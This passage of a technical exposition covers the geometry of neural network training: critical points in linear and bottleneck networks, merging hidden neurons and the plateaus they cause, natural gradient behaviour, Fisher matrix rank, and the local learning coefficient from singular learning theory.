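So far, only one function has fit the data best, and the two flows have differed in how quickly they reached it. If several functions fit the data equally well, the flows can also end at different ones.

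Two copies of the small network side by side compute f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂. Suppose the only training example has input (1, 2) and target 2, and every weight starts at 0.01. Many pairs of slopes (a₁b₁, a₂b₂) fit this example. Under gradient flow, each slope grows at a rate proportional to its size times its input, so the slope with the larger input grows faster and the flow ends near (0.01, 0.995). A network with one weight per input, started from the same slopes, ends near (0.4, 0.8).

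The two-layer network thus tends toward sparse solutions, in which few inputs matter. The natural gradient can remove this tendency. If the Fisher matrix averages over inputs that are uncorrelated and have mean square 1, natural gradient flow in the two-layer network also ends near (0.4, 0.8). But if the matrix averages over only the one training example, and we use the pseudo-inverse, the step is parallel to the ordinary gradient and the flow again ends near (0.01, 0.995).

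In *Depth Without the Magic*, Kerekes, Mészáros and Huszár (2021) tested the effect on a classification task with 1,000 inputs, of which only 20 mattered. With fewer examples than inputs, gradient descent in two-layer or three-layer networks of this kind reached up to 90% accuracy. Natural gradient descent, with the Fisher matrix averaged over the training examples, did no better than chance. It still did worse than gradient descent when the Fisher matrix came from a much larger sample. The task suited gradient descent because the true classifier was sparse, but the result shows that invariance to the parametrization can be a disadvantage. Someone who chooses layers for the bias they give to training may not want an optimiser that removes that bias.

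### Matrices of limited rank

A linear network with several inputs and outputs computes Wx, where W = W_h…W₁ is the product of its h weight matrices. The rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent columns, and the rank of a product is at most the smallest rank among its factors. If the narrowest layer, counting input and output, has width r, the function set consists of all matrices of rank at most r.

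For matrices with k rows and n columns, this set has dimension r(k + n − r). A network with one hidden layer of width r has r(k + n) weights, but we can multiply W₁ on the left by any invertible r-by-r matrix and W₂ on the right by its inverse without changing the product, so the set has r² fewer dimensions than the network has weights. With four inputs, two hidden neurons and three outputs, for example, 14 weights produce a set of dimension 10 inside the 12-dimensional space of 3-by-4 matrices.

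Now take two inputs, one hidden neuron and two outputs. If the column v holds the incoming weights and u the outgoing ones, then W = uvᵀ. Write the entries of W as p and q in the top row and s and t in the bottom row. The function set is given by the single equation

pt − qs = 0.

The set of 2 × 2 matrices of rank at most one has dimension 1 · (2 + 2 − 1) = 3 in a four-dimensional space. It is a cone, because any multiple of a matrix in the set is also in the set. It is not convex, because diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) both have rank one but their midpoint has rank two.

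The cone is smooth except at the zero matrix. At every other point, the derivatives of pt − qs, which are (t, −s, −q, p), give one direction perpendicular to the cone and leave three along it. They all vanish at zero, so the zero matrix is a singular function. A subnetwork can also compute it, since we could delete the hidden neuron. Marchetti and colleagues point out that in all such sets the singular functions are the matrices of rank below r, which a network with a narrower hidden layer can compute.

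Suppose the target is T = diag(2, 1) and the inputs are whitened, meaning that the average of xxᵀ is the identity matrix. The squared L2 distance from Wx to Tx is then the sum of the squared differences between the entries of W and T. At a smooth critical point, the difference T − W must be perpendicular to every direction in which W can move within the set. These directions are the matrices u′vᵀ + uv′ᵀ, for any columns u′ and v′, so the condition becomes

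(T − W)v = 0 and (T − W)ᵀu = 0.

Together these say that T turns v into a multiple of u and turns u back into a multiple of v. Since T doubles the first coordinate and keeps the second, v must lie along one of the two axes. Only two smooth functions qualify:

| Function | Squared distance to T | Critical weights | Rank of Jacobian | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2, 0) | 1 | its whole fiber | 3 | global minimum |
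| diag(0, 1) | 4 | its whole fiber | 3 | saddle |
| zero matrix | 5 | only u = v = 0 | 0 | saddle |

A path along the cone shows that diag(0, 1) is a saddle. For an angle α, let w = (sin α, cos α) and take W = wwᵀT, which has rank one. Its squared distance to T is 4 − 3 sin²α, which falls steadily from 4 at diag(0, 1) to 1 at diag(2, 0). Each matrix on this path is the closest to T among those with output direction w. Lejay and colleagues call the set of these matrices the critical thalweg, after the geographical term for the line along the bottom of a valley. They prove that the thalweg contains every critical point, and in their experiments gradient descent quickly approached it and then moved along it to the minimum.

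### Pure and spurious critical points

The critical points in the table have two origins. Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, call a critical weight setting pure if its function is a smooth point of the function set and a critical point of the loss on that set. They call every other critical setting spurious, such as u = 0 in the earlier example with w = u³.

All weights that compute diag(0, 1) are pure critical points, because the obstacle is the shape of the set of functions the network can compute. The setting a = b = 0 in abx is a spurious critical point, and so is u = v = 0 here, where a small move along the cone towards diag(1, 0) would reduce the loss. In the 2025 slides *Neuromanifolds*, Kohn subdivides the critical points that come from function space according to whether their function is a smooth or a singular point of that space.

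If the Jacobian's rank equals the dimension of the function set, the highest it can be, then any critical setting of the weights is pure. Small changes to the weights can then move the function in any direction along the set, so if the loss is flat in the weights, it is also flat on the set. A spurious point can therefore occur only where the Jacobian's rank is below this maximum. A lower rank does not always produce a spurious point, however. With u = 0 and v = (1, 0), the Jacobian of the bottleneck network has rank two instead of three, but the gradient is not zero, so the point is not critical.

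Marchetti and colleagues give an example with two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and the identity matrix I as the target. Let W₁ have rows (½, ½) and (1, 1), and let W₂ have rows (1, 0) and (1, 0). Every entry of the product W₂W₁ is ½, so the error R = I − W₂W₁ has rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½). Apart from a factor of −2, the gradients with respect to W₂ and W₁ are RW₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀR, and both are zero. These weights are therefore a critical point, even though the network can represent the target exactly with other weights.

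Changing the first row of W₂ to (1 + 2ε, −ε) leaves the product W₂W₁ the same, because the two changes cancel when multiplied by the rows of W₁. But W₂ᵀR now has rows (ε, −ε) and (−½ε, ½ε), so the gradient is no longer zero. However small ε is, the new setting computes the same function as the critical one, and a small step from it can lower or raise the loss. The critical setting is therefore neither a local minimum nor a local maximum, so it is a saddle.

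Trager and colleagues prove that this kind of escape exists for linear networks of any depth. If the rank of W is below r and the loss is not flat at W in the full space of matrices, every critical setting of the weights that produces W is a saddle. When the loss is smooth and convex (its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points), every bad minimum, meaning a local minimum that is not global, is therefore pure. We can then look for bad minima in the function set instead of among the weight settings.

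### Networks without a bottleneck

Trager and colleagues call an architecture filling if no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. Its function set is the whole space of matrices, which is flat and convex, so the only critical points of a smooth convex loss on that space are global minima. Any other critical point in weight space is therefore spurious, and hence a saddle. This means that every local minimum in weight space is global, for any data and any smooth convex loss. Laurent and von Brecht had proved this in 2017, and the geometric argument explains why it holds.

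Gradient descent can be slow even when there are no bad minima. With diagonal weight matrices, two hidden neurons and target diag(2, 1), each diagonal entry of W follows the same law as abx. If all the diagonal weights start at 0.01, under gradient flow the entry with target 2 reaches half its target after about 2.5 units of time, and the entry with target 1 does so after about 4.6.

*Exact natural gradient in deep linear networks* (Bernacchia, Lengyel and Hennequin, 2018) derives what the natural gradient does instead. If all the weight matrices are square and invertible, and T is the least-squares solution, each of the h layers contributes (T − W)/h to the velocity of their product W. So W moves in a straight line at velocity T − W, and both entries get halfway to their targets after about 0.7 units of time. The Fisher matrix is singular and so has infinitely many generalised inverses,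 but the paper proves that they all produce the same motion of W. The result does not cover starting points at a saddle, such as zero weights.

Some of this reasoning extends to nonlinear networks. Trager and colleagues expect that a network with far more weights than training examples can produce any list of predictions on those examples. If so, with a convex loss, every critical point that isn't a global minimum would be spurious. But their proof that spurious points are saddles relies on matrix multiplication, and Marchetti and colleagues note that spurious points can be local minima in some networks with polynomial activations.

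### Networks with a bottleneck

If some hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, the architecture is non-filling, and its function set is curved and non-convex. Even a convex loss may then have several minima on this set. However, Baldi and Hornik showed in 1989 that squared error produces no bad minima for networks with one hidden layer, and Kawaguchi extended the result to deeper networks in 2016.

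The geometric explanation uses singular values, the numbers σ₁, σ₂, … by which a matrix stretches certain perpendicular directions. For diag(2, 1) they are 2 and 1. Trager and colleagues show that, if the target's singular values are distinct and positive, each critical point on the smooth part of the set is the target with r of those values kept and the rest set to zero, where r is the width of the bottleneck. A 10-by-10 target and a bottleneck of width 3 give 120 such points, one for each choice of three values. The squared distance from a critical point to the target is the sum of the squares of the values set to zero. If one of these is larger than a value that was kept, rotating the kept value's direction toward the larger value's direction lowers the loss. The only local minimum is therefore the point with the r largest values, which is also the global minimum.

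*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) describes the critical points in the same way, as lists of ones and zeros that record which singular values the network keeps. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) applies the count to networks that must respect a symmetry of the data. Training on transformed copies of the data gives the same critical functions as building the symmetry into the network, while penalizing the network for breaking the symmetry gives more of them.

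The inputs don't have to be white. Let P be the square root of the average of xxᵀ. Apart from a constant, the squared error is the plain squared distance between WP and a fixed matrix. If P is invertible, multiplying by P maps the set of matrices of rank at most r onto itself, so the problem is the same as before. Lejay and colleagues prove that there are no bad minima, assuming only that the inputs have full rank.

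A different weighting of the errors can destroy the result. In the bottleneck network with target diag(2, 1), suppose that errors in the off-diagonal entries q and s count K times as much as the others:

loss = (p − 2)² + (t − 1)² + K(q² + s²).

This is still a convex quadratic function of W. Near diag(0, 1), write t = 1 + τ. The equation of the cone gives p = qs/t, which is approximately qs, and the loss becomes

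4 − 4qs + K(q² + s²) + τ²

to second order. With K = 1, moving along q = s changes the loss by −2q², so diag(0, 1) is a saddle. With K = 3, the same move changes it by +2q², every other direction also leads uphill, and diag(0, 1) is a local minimum with loss 4. The global minimum is still diag(2, 0), with loss 1. A network with one hidden neuron can therefore get stuck at the worse solution, although its loss is convex on the space of matrices.

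Such a loss can arise from an ordinary regression model. Suppose the only inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they occur equally often. If the noise variance is 1 for the first output on the first input and for the second output on the second input, but ⅓ for the other two combinations, the negative log-likelihood weights the errors in this way with K = 3. The trouble arises because the noise varies across combinations of input and output. If each output's noise level were the same for every input, we could rescale the outputs and recover the ordinary problem. In this theorem, "quadratic loss" therefore means squared error over the data. The theorem doesn't cover every quadratic function of the matrix, nor does it cover a classifier trained with the softmax loss.

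Trager and colleagues tested how often changing the distance produces more than one local minimum on the set of rank-one 3-by-3 matrices. Ordinary squared distance has three critical points, one of which is a minimum. They ran 2,000 trials, each with a random linear change to the distance and a random target. There was still one local minimum in 597 trials, but there were two in 1,005, three in 365 and four in 33. They call the experiment rudimentary, and a random change of distance is not a typical training loss, but it shows that squared error is exceptional in having only one local minimum.

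From almost any target in the plane, the ordinary distance to a circle has two critical points, the nearest and farthest points on the circle. *Critical Points of Degenerate Metrics on Algebraic Varieties* (Marchetti, Connelly and colleagues, 2025) replaces x² + y² with 4x² + y² as the squared distance. For the same circle, a target near the centre then has four critical points, two of which are local minima.

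Too few examples can leave W partly undetermined. A single example with input (1, 0) and output (2, 0) fixes only its first column. In the bottleneck network, every matrix with top row (2, q) and bottom row (0, 0) then fits perfectly, so the minima form a line. For generic quadratic losses that leave enough directions undetermined, Marchetti, Connelly and colleagues prove that the critical points are the perfect fits plus finitely many others. The others lie where the function set folds over when we project it along the undetermined directions. The positions of these folds depend on the inputs, not the target outputs. If no perfect fit exists, the best function must lie on a fold.

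### What the Fisher matrix shows and leaves out

With full-rank inputs and a fixed noise level, the Fisher matrix of a linear network has the same rank as the map from small changes in the weights to small changes in W. For a network with one hidden layer, k outputs and n inputs, Trager and colleagues' formula for this rank reduces to

n · rank(W₂) + k · rank(W₁) − rank(W₂) · rank(W₁).

In the example from Marchetti and colleagues, both factors have rank one, so the Fisher matrix has rank 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. After the ε-change, W₂ has rank two and the Fisher matrix has rank 4 + 2 − 2 = 4. The rank thus distinguishes the spurious critical point from its neighbour, which the function set alone cannot do because both settings compute the same function.

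The rank of the Fisher matrix doesn't determine whether a loss can have bad minima. The rank is three for the bottleneck network at typical weights, and also for a network that fixes s at 0 and has one free weight for each of the other three entries. A smooth convex loss has no bad minima on the second network's function set, which is a flat three-dimensional space, but can have them on the bottleneck network's cone.

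Measuring Fisher lengths at many points, not just the rank, would distinguish the curved cone from the flat space. But as with the parabola, these lengths don't capture how the set sits in the larger space. In the expansion near diag(0, 1), the Fisher metric gives K(q² + s²) + τ², which is positive in every direction for both K = 1 and K = 3. The term −4qs comes from the bend of the cone, p ≈ qs, multiplied by the remaining error of 2 in p. Whether diag(0, 1) is a saddle or a minimum depends on which contribution is larger, and the Fisher matrix at that point contains only the first.

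## Two hidden neurons that merge into one

In a linear network, the Jacobian loses rank when a weight matrix does. A network with a curved activation can also lose rank when two of its hidden neurons come to do the same job. The smallest network in which this can happen has one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = u₁ s(w₁x) + u₂ s(w₂x)

The activation s is a smooth function such as tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari used this network in 2000 to study why training often stalls, and it is still the standard minimal example.

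### Where the Jacobian loses rank

The Jacobian has four columns, the derivatives of the output with respect to u₁, u₂, w₁ and w₂:

s(w₁x), s(w₂x), u₁x s′(w₁x), u₂x s′(w₂x).

Each column is a function of x. At typical weights, and with enough different inputs, the four columns are linearly independent, so the rank is four.

If u₂ = 0, the last column is zero and the rank falls to three. The second neuron then contributes nothing to the output, whatever the value of w₂.

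If w₁ = w₂ = w, the first two columns are both s(wx) and the last two are both multiples of x s′(wx), so the rank falls to two. The network now computes (u₁ + u₂) s(wx), which needs only one neuron. Because tanh is an odd function, w₁ = −w₂ has the same effect.

With a fixed noise level, the Fisher matrix has the same rank as the Jacobian, so at a merger it gives zero length to two independent directions. One changes the output weights, for example from u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 3 to 2 and 2, which doesn't alter the function at all because only their sum matters. The other raises w₁ by 0.03 and lowers w₂ by 0.01. These changes cancel to first order when multiplied by the original output weights, 1 and 3, but they have a small second-order effect.

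To see how small, write v for u₁ + u₂, m for the weighted average (u₁w₁ + u₂w₂)/v, and d for the gap w₂ − w₁. Expanding around m gives

f(x) = v s(mx) + (u₁u₂/2v) d² x² s″(mx) + terms in d³ and higher powers.

The term linear in d vanishes because the weighted average already accounts for it. In the example, the gap has size 0.04 and the function changes by about 0.0006 x² s″(mx).

A small change in d therefore changes the output in proportion to d, so its squared Fisher length is proportional to d². One eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix shrinks at this rate as the neurons merge, and another shrinks much faster. If we move output weight from one neuron to the other, adjustments to w₁ and w₂ can cancel all of the change in output except a part proportional to d³, so the squared length is proportional to d⁶. When d is 0.1, d² is 0.01 and d⁶ is 0.000001.

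Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *Lightlike Neuromanifolds, Occam's Razor and Deep Learning*, call the rank of the Fisher matrix the local dimensionality of the model. They distinguish intrinsic singularities, which come from the architecture, from observed ones, which come from too little data. For example, if a network has one output, a Fisher matrix averaged over three inputs has rank at most three, even if the two neurons are quite different.

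### Rank-deficient weights and singular functions

Two weight settings that compute the same function can have different ranks. For example, the network computes 4 tanh(x) with output weights 1 and 3 and both incoming weights at 1, where the rank is two. It also computes 4 tanh(x) with output weights 4 and 0 and incoming weights 1 and 5, where the rank is three.

The function 4 tanh(x) is also singular, which is a separate fact about the shape of the function set. Giving the silent neuron a small output weight ε lets the network reach 4 tanh(x) + ε tanh(w₂x) for any w₂. The functions tanh(w₂x) for different positive values of w₂ are linearly independent, so the network can move away from 4 tanh(x) in infinitely many independent directions. If the set were smooth and four-dimensional at this function, there would be only four.

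*Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds* (Amari, Park and Ozeki, 2006) makes the same distinction by treating all weight settings that compute the same function as a single point. The weight space is smooth, but the resulting space has cone-like points where a whole family of settings has been combined into one.

A Jacobian can lose rank at a weight setting whose function is not singular, and it can have full rank at one whose function is. The network abx has a Jacobian of rank zero at a = b = 0, but its possible functions form a line, parameterized by the slope ab, and the zero function is an ordinary point on that line. Conversely, a curve of functions can cross itself with nonzero velocity on each pass. The Jacobian then has full rank at both weight settings that produce the crossing, although the function there is singular.

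### What fails in classical statistics

The Cramér–Rao bound uses the inverse of the Fisher matrix to limit how precise an estimate can be, but that inverse doesn't exist at a merger. The expansion in d suggests that the data determine d² about as well as an ordinary parameter, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n for n observations. If the true gap is zero, the error in d therefore shrinks only like the fourth root of 1/n. With 10,000 observations, ignoring constant factors, the error is about 0.01 for an ordinary parameter and 0.1 for the gap.

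Common rules for choosing a model's size also fail at these singularities. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalize a model for each parameter, and the derivation of both penalties assumes that estimates follow a bell curve whose spread is the inverse Fisher matrix. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2001), in *Geometrical Singularities in the Neuromanifold of Multilayer Perceptrons*, had already warned that such criteria don't apply at singularities. This matters when deciding whether a smaller network would be enough, because the smaller network's functions are exactly the singular ones in the larger network's set.

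A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well a large and a small model fit the data, has the same difficulty. When the small model is true and the large one is regular, k extra parameters raise the log-likelihood by k/2 on average, whatever the number of data points n. Amari and colleagues (2006) report Fukumizu's finding that for some neural networks this gain grows like log n instead. Fitting a redundant neuron selects, from all possible w₂, the one that best matches the noise, so the neuron fits more noise than its number of weights suggests.

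### Why gradient descent stalls

Suppose now that the target needs two different neurons. Let the merged network have the best single-neuron fit, and let e(x) be the remaining error, the target minus the output. If we open a small gap d while keeping v and m fixed, half the mean squared error changes by

−(u₁u₂/2v) H d², where H = E[e(x) x² s″(mx)].

The numbers v and H depend only on the function, but the product u₁u₂ also depends on how the neurons split the output weight. For example, when v = 2 and H = −1, output weights of 1 and 1 compute the same function as output weights of 3 and −1. With weights 1 and 1, the loss changes by +0.25d², so separating the neurons makes the fit worse. With weights 3 and −1, the loss changes by −0.75d², so separating them improves the fit.

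All the settings with two positive output weights are therefore local minima in this example, provided that the single-neuron fit is a strict minimum for one neuron. They form a line segment along which the loss is constant. Fukumizu and Amari proved more generally that the best weights of a smaller network can become a local minimum or a saddle of a larger one, as *Metaheuristic Design of Feedforward Neural Networks* (2017) summarises. Unlike in deep linear networks, where spurious critical points are always saddles, some here are local minima, so gradient descent can get stuck even though the network could represent a better function.

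Amari, Ozeki and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamics of Learning in MLP*, track the weights during training. First v and m quickly settle at the best single-neuron fit, and then the gap shrinks towards zero. Near the merger, the gradient in the remaining directions is tiny, so the loss plateaus. With random training examples, however, the output weights still drift slowly. Once one of these weights changes sign, the network is on the part of the line where separating the neurons lowers the loss, and training resumes. The line is called a Milnor attractor because it attracts a sizeable share of starting points, even though some points on it repel.

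Training on random examples can also make the trap stronger. *Noise-induced degeneration in online learning* (Sato, Tsutsui and Fujiwara, 2020) trained the two-neuron network on one random input at a time, with target 2 tanh(x) − tanh(4x). When the inputs had variance 1, the slope of the average loss first drew the incoming weights together, and then the fluctuations drew the output weights together too. About 20% of the runs stayed near the merger for an extremely long time. The average escape was fastest at an input variance of about 0.07 and slower at lower and higher variances. The paper interprets this as an optimal amount of noise, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because changing the input variance also changes the average loss.

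The problem is milder in networks with several outputs. Each hidden neuron has a vector of output weights, and if the two vectors point in different directions, no weighted average can cancel the first-order effect of the gap on every output. In the 2018 article, Amari and colleagues show that the attracting segment generally disappears. They trained networks with 1,000 inputs and two hidden neurons. With one output, the hidden neurons' weight vectors lined up during roughly the first 2,000 steps and training stalled. With two outputs, they didn't line up and the plateau was milder, though it didn't vanish, because large networks have many ordinary saddles with very small slopes around them.

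### The natural gradient near a merger

The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient divided by the squared Fisher length, which is proportional to d² for a unit change in the gap d between the neurons. When the target needs two neurons, the ordinary gradient in d is proportional to d, so the natural gradient is proportional to 1/d and grows as the neurons get closer.

*On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, by Inoue, Park and Okada, derives this behaviour for a network with many inputs, two hidden neurons and output weights fixed at 1. The network learns from a "teacher", a network of the same kind whose two weight vectors are separated by an angle κ. When the angle between the learner's two weight vectors is small, gradient descent widens it at a speed proportional to the angle, while natural gradient descent widens it at a speed inversely proportional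 to the angle.

In their calculations, the plateau under gradient descent lasted about κ⁻³ units of time, so halving the angle between the teacher's neurons made it eight times longer. Natural gradient descent with a small learning rate had almost no plateau at any angle.

Rattray and Saad studied larger networks in *Analysis of Natural Gradient Descent for Multilayer Neural Networks*. They gave both methods the best possible learning rate at every moment, which makes the comparison fair. Their networks had K hidden neurons and learned from a teacher network of the same size, in the limit of very many inputs. The time to escape the plateau grew like K² with the natural gradient, compared with K^(8/3) in an earlier analysis of gradient descent. Going from 10 to 100 hidden neurons therefore multiplies the escape time by 100 for the natural gradient and by about 460 for gradient descent.

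The plateau remains in this comparison because the best learning rates are large. Rattray and Saad found that with very small steps, it disappears completely for the natural gradient but still takes up most of the training time for gradient descent. As in the earlier examples of overshooting, a speed proportional to 1/d is harmless only if the steps are short. Both studies also assume that the exact Fisher matrix is available, which requires knowing the input distribution.

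In the 2018 article, Amari and colleagues find that when a single neuron is enough to match the target, gradient descent closes the gap at a speed proportional to d³. Under the natural gradient, the error in the function decays exponentially, with no slowdown. Their equations also imply that if the output weights are unequal, such as 0.5 and 1.5, the natural gradient can remove one neuron's contribution instead of merging the two. In that example, a small gap shrinks only to about half its starting size, while the weaker neuron's output weight fades to zero.

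### Is the slowness intrinsic?

Esser and Nielsen (2026), in *Characterizing Learning Dynamics under Relative Reparameterization of Singular Models*, analyse the case of a redundant neuron, along with a similar one in which a model fits two overlapping bell curves to data that come from a single curve. For the bell curves, where only the two means vary, they find that the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix is proportional to the square of the gap ε. Each gradient step then shrinks the error by a factor of about 1 − cε², for some constant c, so the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grows like 1/ε². They derive the same factor for the two-neuron network. (The d⁶ eigenvalue doesn't alter this, since it belongs to shifts of output weight that leave a merged function unchanged.)

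To fix the slowness, they describe the second neuron relative to the first, training w₁ and the difference Δ = w₂ − w₁ instead of w₁ and w₂, and do the same for the output weights. They state that gradient descent then converges at a steady rate even at the merger, so they conclude that the slowness comes from the coordinates and is not intrinsic to the model.

The remedy conflicts with one of their own theorems. If T is the matrix of derivatives of the old coordinates with respect to the new ones, the Fisher matrix changes from F to TᵀFT. Here T is invertible, so the Fisher matrix has the same rank in both coordinate systems. Their proof for the bell curves relies on the loss having positive curvature in Δ at the merger, which it does. But a small change in Δ there has the same first-order effect as a suitable change in the first mean, so some combination of the two still has no first-order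 effect. The same holds for Δ and w₁ in the network.

A small calculation confirms this. Suppose both output weights are fixed at the same value, the target is a single neuron, and the loss is d⁴/8 once the average incoming weight has settled. Gradient flow in the coordinates w₁ and w₂ then closes the gap d at speed d³. In the coordinates w₁ and Δ, it closes the gap even more slowly, at speed 0.4d³. The natural gradient closes it at speed d/2 in either coordinate system.

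| Method | Time to halve a gap of 0.1 | Time to halve a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow in w₁ and w₂ | 150 | 15,000 |
| Gradient flow in w₁ and Δ | 375 | 37,500 |
| Gradient flow in the average weight and d² | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Natural gradient flow, either w₁ and w₂ or w₁ and Δ | 1.4 | 1.4 |

A change of coordinates can restore speed, as the third row shows, but it has to use the square of the gap. The output depends on d² to first order, so the loss is an ordinary parabola in d². Amari and colleagues used coordinates of this kind in their 2018 analysis. Because the square root has infinite slope at zero, the change has no smooth inverse at the merger, so the rule that the rank must stay the same does not apply.

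Esser and Nielsen's results for the natural gradient are also inconsistent. In one theorem, they state that natural gradient descent on the two bell curves loses its steady rate in the original coordinates as the true means approach each other, but keeps it in the relative ones. Later they argue that the natural gradient behaves the same in all coordinates. The later claim is right for this change of coordinates, and because the change is linear, even finite steps agree. The natural gradient halves the gap in the same time however small the gap is, so the theorem's claim about the original coordinates is wrong for an exact Fisher matrix. In their proof, they attribute the lost rate to errors that the inverse matrix amplifies. This is a problem in practice, because dividing by a tiny squared length also magnifies any noise in the gradient, but it concerns estimation, not the rate of the exact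 method.

Their conclusion that the slow training isn't intrinsic therefore holds, although the relative coordinates don't establish it. The loss of statistical precision, by contrast, doesn't depend on the optimiser, because no training method can determine a gap near zero more precisely than the data allow.

### From saddle to saddle

A network that starts with small weights may pass several such obstacles in turn. It begins near the zero function, where each neuron contributes almost nothing to the output, then learns what one neuron can represent, and only later separates its neurons to represent more. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, describe this saddle-to-saddle behaviour as gradient flow that stays close to a sequence of saddles while learning one feature at a time. The linear network with target diag(2, 1) similarly learned the entry 2 well before the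 entry 1.

Simpler functions come first in this sequence, which may explain why training often produces simple solutions. Zhang, Saxe and Latham argued this for several architectures in a 2026 ICLR paper. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists their mechanism alongside other explanations and notes that the literature uses several non-equivalent notions of simplicity.

In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, Maleknia and Sato (2026) traced the stages of training in the two-neuron tanh network. Their target was 2 tanh(x), which one neuron can match, and they trained for two million steps on 100 examples, with and without noise in the target values. The weights first stayed on a plateau, then moved slowly through a region near the correct function. With noisy data, they later left that region, and the network fit the noise with its spare neuron. The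 plateau had two unstable directions, while the region near the correct function typically had one.

Maleknia and Sato call both regions saddles, but they also prove that weights matching the target exactly are almost never critical points when the data contain noise. The second saddle must therefore lie slightly away from those weights, at the best single-neuron fit to the noisy data.

Whether a network learns features in sequence depends on the optimiser. Muon, a widely used method for training large networks, replaces each weight matrix's gradient with a matrix whose singular values are all equal, so strong and weak features grow at the same speed. Jacobs and Burkholz show for deep linear models that Muon learns features in parallel when it uses all the data at each step. Small random batches restore the sequence, because when the gradient is small compared with the noise, the average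 Muon update becomes roughly proportional to the gradient and training again resembles gradient flow. The natural gradient also removed the sequence in the diag(2, 1) example, so escaping plateaus quickly can mean losing a preference for simple functions.

### Singular learning theory and the local learning coefficient

At a merger, some directions have length zero under the Fisher metric, but the metric doesn't show how fast the function changes along them at higher order. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed using algebraic geometry, captures this higher-order behaviour by measuring volumes in weight space. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) adapts his measure of complexity to the neighbourhood of a single solution.

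Take a weight setting w* at which the loss has a local minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ (−log ε)^(q−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and the whole number q is the multiplicity. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) interprets λ as the extra information needed to halve an already small error. If q = 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so locating the smaller region takes λ more bits.

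In a regular model with k parameters, the loss rises quadratically in every direction from its minimum. The weights with loss below ε form an ellipsoid whose widths are proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(k/2). This gives λ = k/2, the same k/2 that appears in BIC.

Now take the loss (ab)², which is the mean squared error of the network abx when the target is zero and the inputs have mean square 1. Let a and b range from −1 to 1. The loss is below ε where |ab| < r, with r = √ε. In the quarter where both weights are positive, the region has area r for a below r, and for each larger a it has height r/a. The total area is therefore

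4(r + ∫ r/a da, from r to 1) = 4r(1 + log(1/r)) = 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

The exponent is ½ and the multiplicity is 2. The table compares this region's share of the square with the share for an ordinary bowl, a² + b².

| ε | Share with (ab)² < ε | Share with a² + b² < ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33% | 0.79% |
| 0.0001 | 5.6% | 0.0079% |
| 0.000001 | 0.79% | 0.000079% |

For the bowl, each hundredfold reduction in ε divides the share by 100, as expected for λ = 1. For (ab)², the same reduction divides the share by 5.9 the first time and by 7.1 the second. This factor approaches 10 as ε shrinks, but slowly because of the logarithm.

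Half the rank of the Jacobian can replace half the parameter count as the value of λ only where the loss rises quadratically in every direction that leaves the set of perfect fits. The loss does this at a = 0.5, b = 0, where it is close to 0.25b² and the low-loss region is a strip of width proportional to √ε. The rank there is one, and λ is ½. At the origin, two lines of perfect fits cross, and along the diagonal a = b between them the loss rises only as a⁴. The rank there is zero, but λ is still ½.

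In general, half the rank is a lower bound, because each direction that changes the output to first order contributes ½ and the remaining directions can also contribute. For the two-neuron network with a single-neuron target, the expansion in d gives the contributions at a merger with two nonzero output weights. The loss is quadratic in the errors of v and m, which contribute ½ each, and quartic in the gap d, which contributes ¼ because d⁴ < ε means |d| < ε^(1/4). The remaining direction moves output weight between the neurons and contributes nothing.

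| Weights that match the target | Rank | Half the rank | λ | Half the parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons merged, both active | 2 | 1 | 5/4 | 2 |
| Second neuron silent, with a different incoming weight | 3 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 2 |

The shortcut fails in the first row and works in the second. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) cites Watanabe's general result that a region's coefficient is the smallest of its local coefficients, so the network as a whole has λ = 5/4. Merged neurons therefore take up most of the low-loss volume when ε is small enough.

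The difference matters for choosing a model. When models fit the data equally well, a Bayesian comparison penalizes each by a factor of about n^λ, whereas the BIC penalty is n^(k/2). With 10,000 examples from a single neuron, BIC favors the one-neuron model over the two-neuron model by a factor of about 10,000, because the two-neuron model has two extra weights. The learning coefficients are 1 and 5/4, so the actual factor is about 10, ignoring constants. BIC therefore greatly overstates the evidence against the larger network.

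The Fisher matrix at the merger doesn't determine λ, but its behaviour near the merger can help. *Dead Directions* (2026) proves, under some conditions, that if the function first changes at order k along a direction that leaves the set of perfect fits, the corresponding Fisher eigenvalue shrinks like the distance to the power 2(k − 1). For the gap, the eigenvalue shrinks like d², so k = 2. The loss then rises like d⁴, which gives the contribution of ¼. The d⁶ eigenvalue belongs to a direction along the set of perfect fits, so applying the result to it would wrongly give k = 4.

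Multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change λ, so the L2 and Fisher metrics give the same λ in regression with a fixed noise level. The same is true of any two measures of error that stay within a constant factor of each other near the solution.

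## Networks with polynomial activations

The set of functions that a tanh network can compute is hard to describe exactly because it lies in an infinite-dimensional space. If the activation is a polynomial, the network's output is a polynomial of limited degree, which can be specified by a finite list of coefficients. Kileel, Trager and Bruna (2019), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, began to study such networks with algebraic geometry, the study of solution sets of polynomial equations. Marchetti and colleagues later named the field neuroalgebraic geometry.

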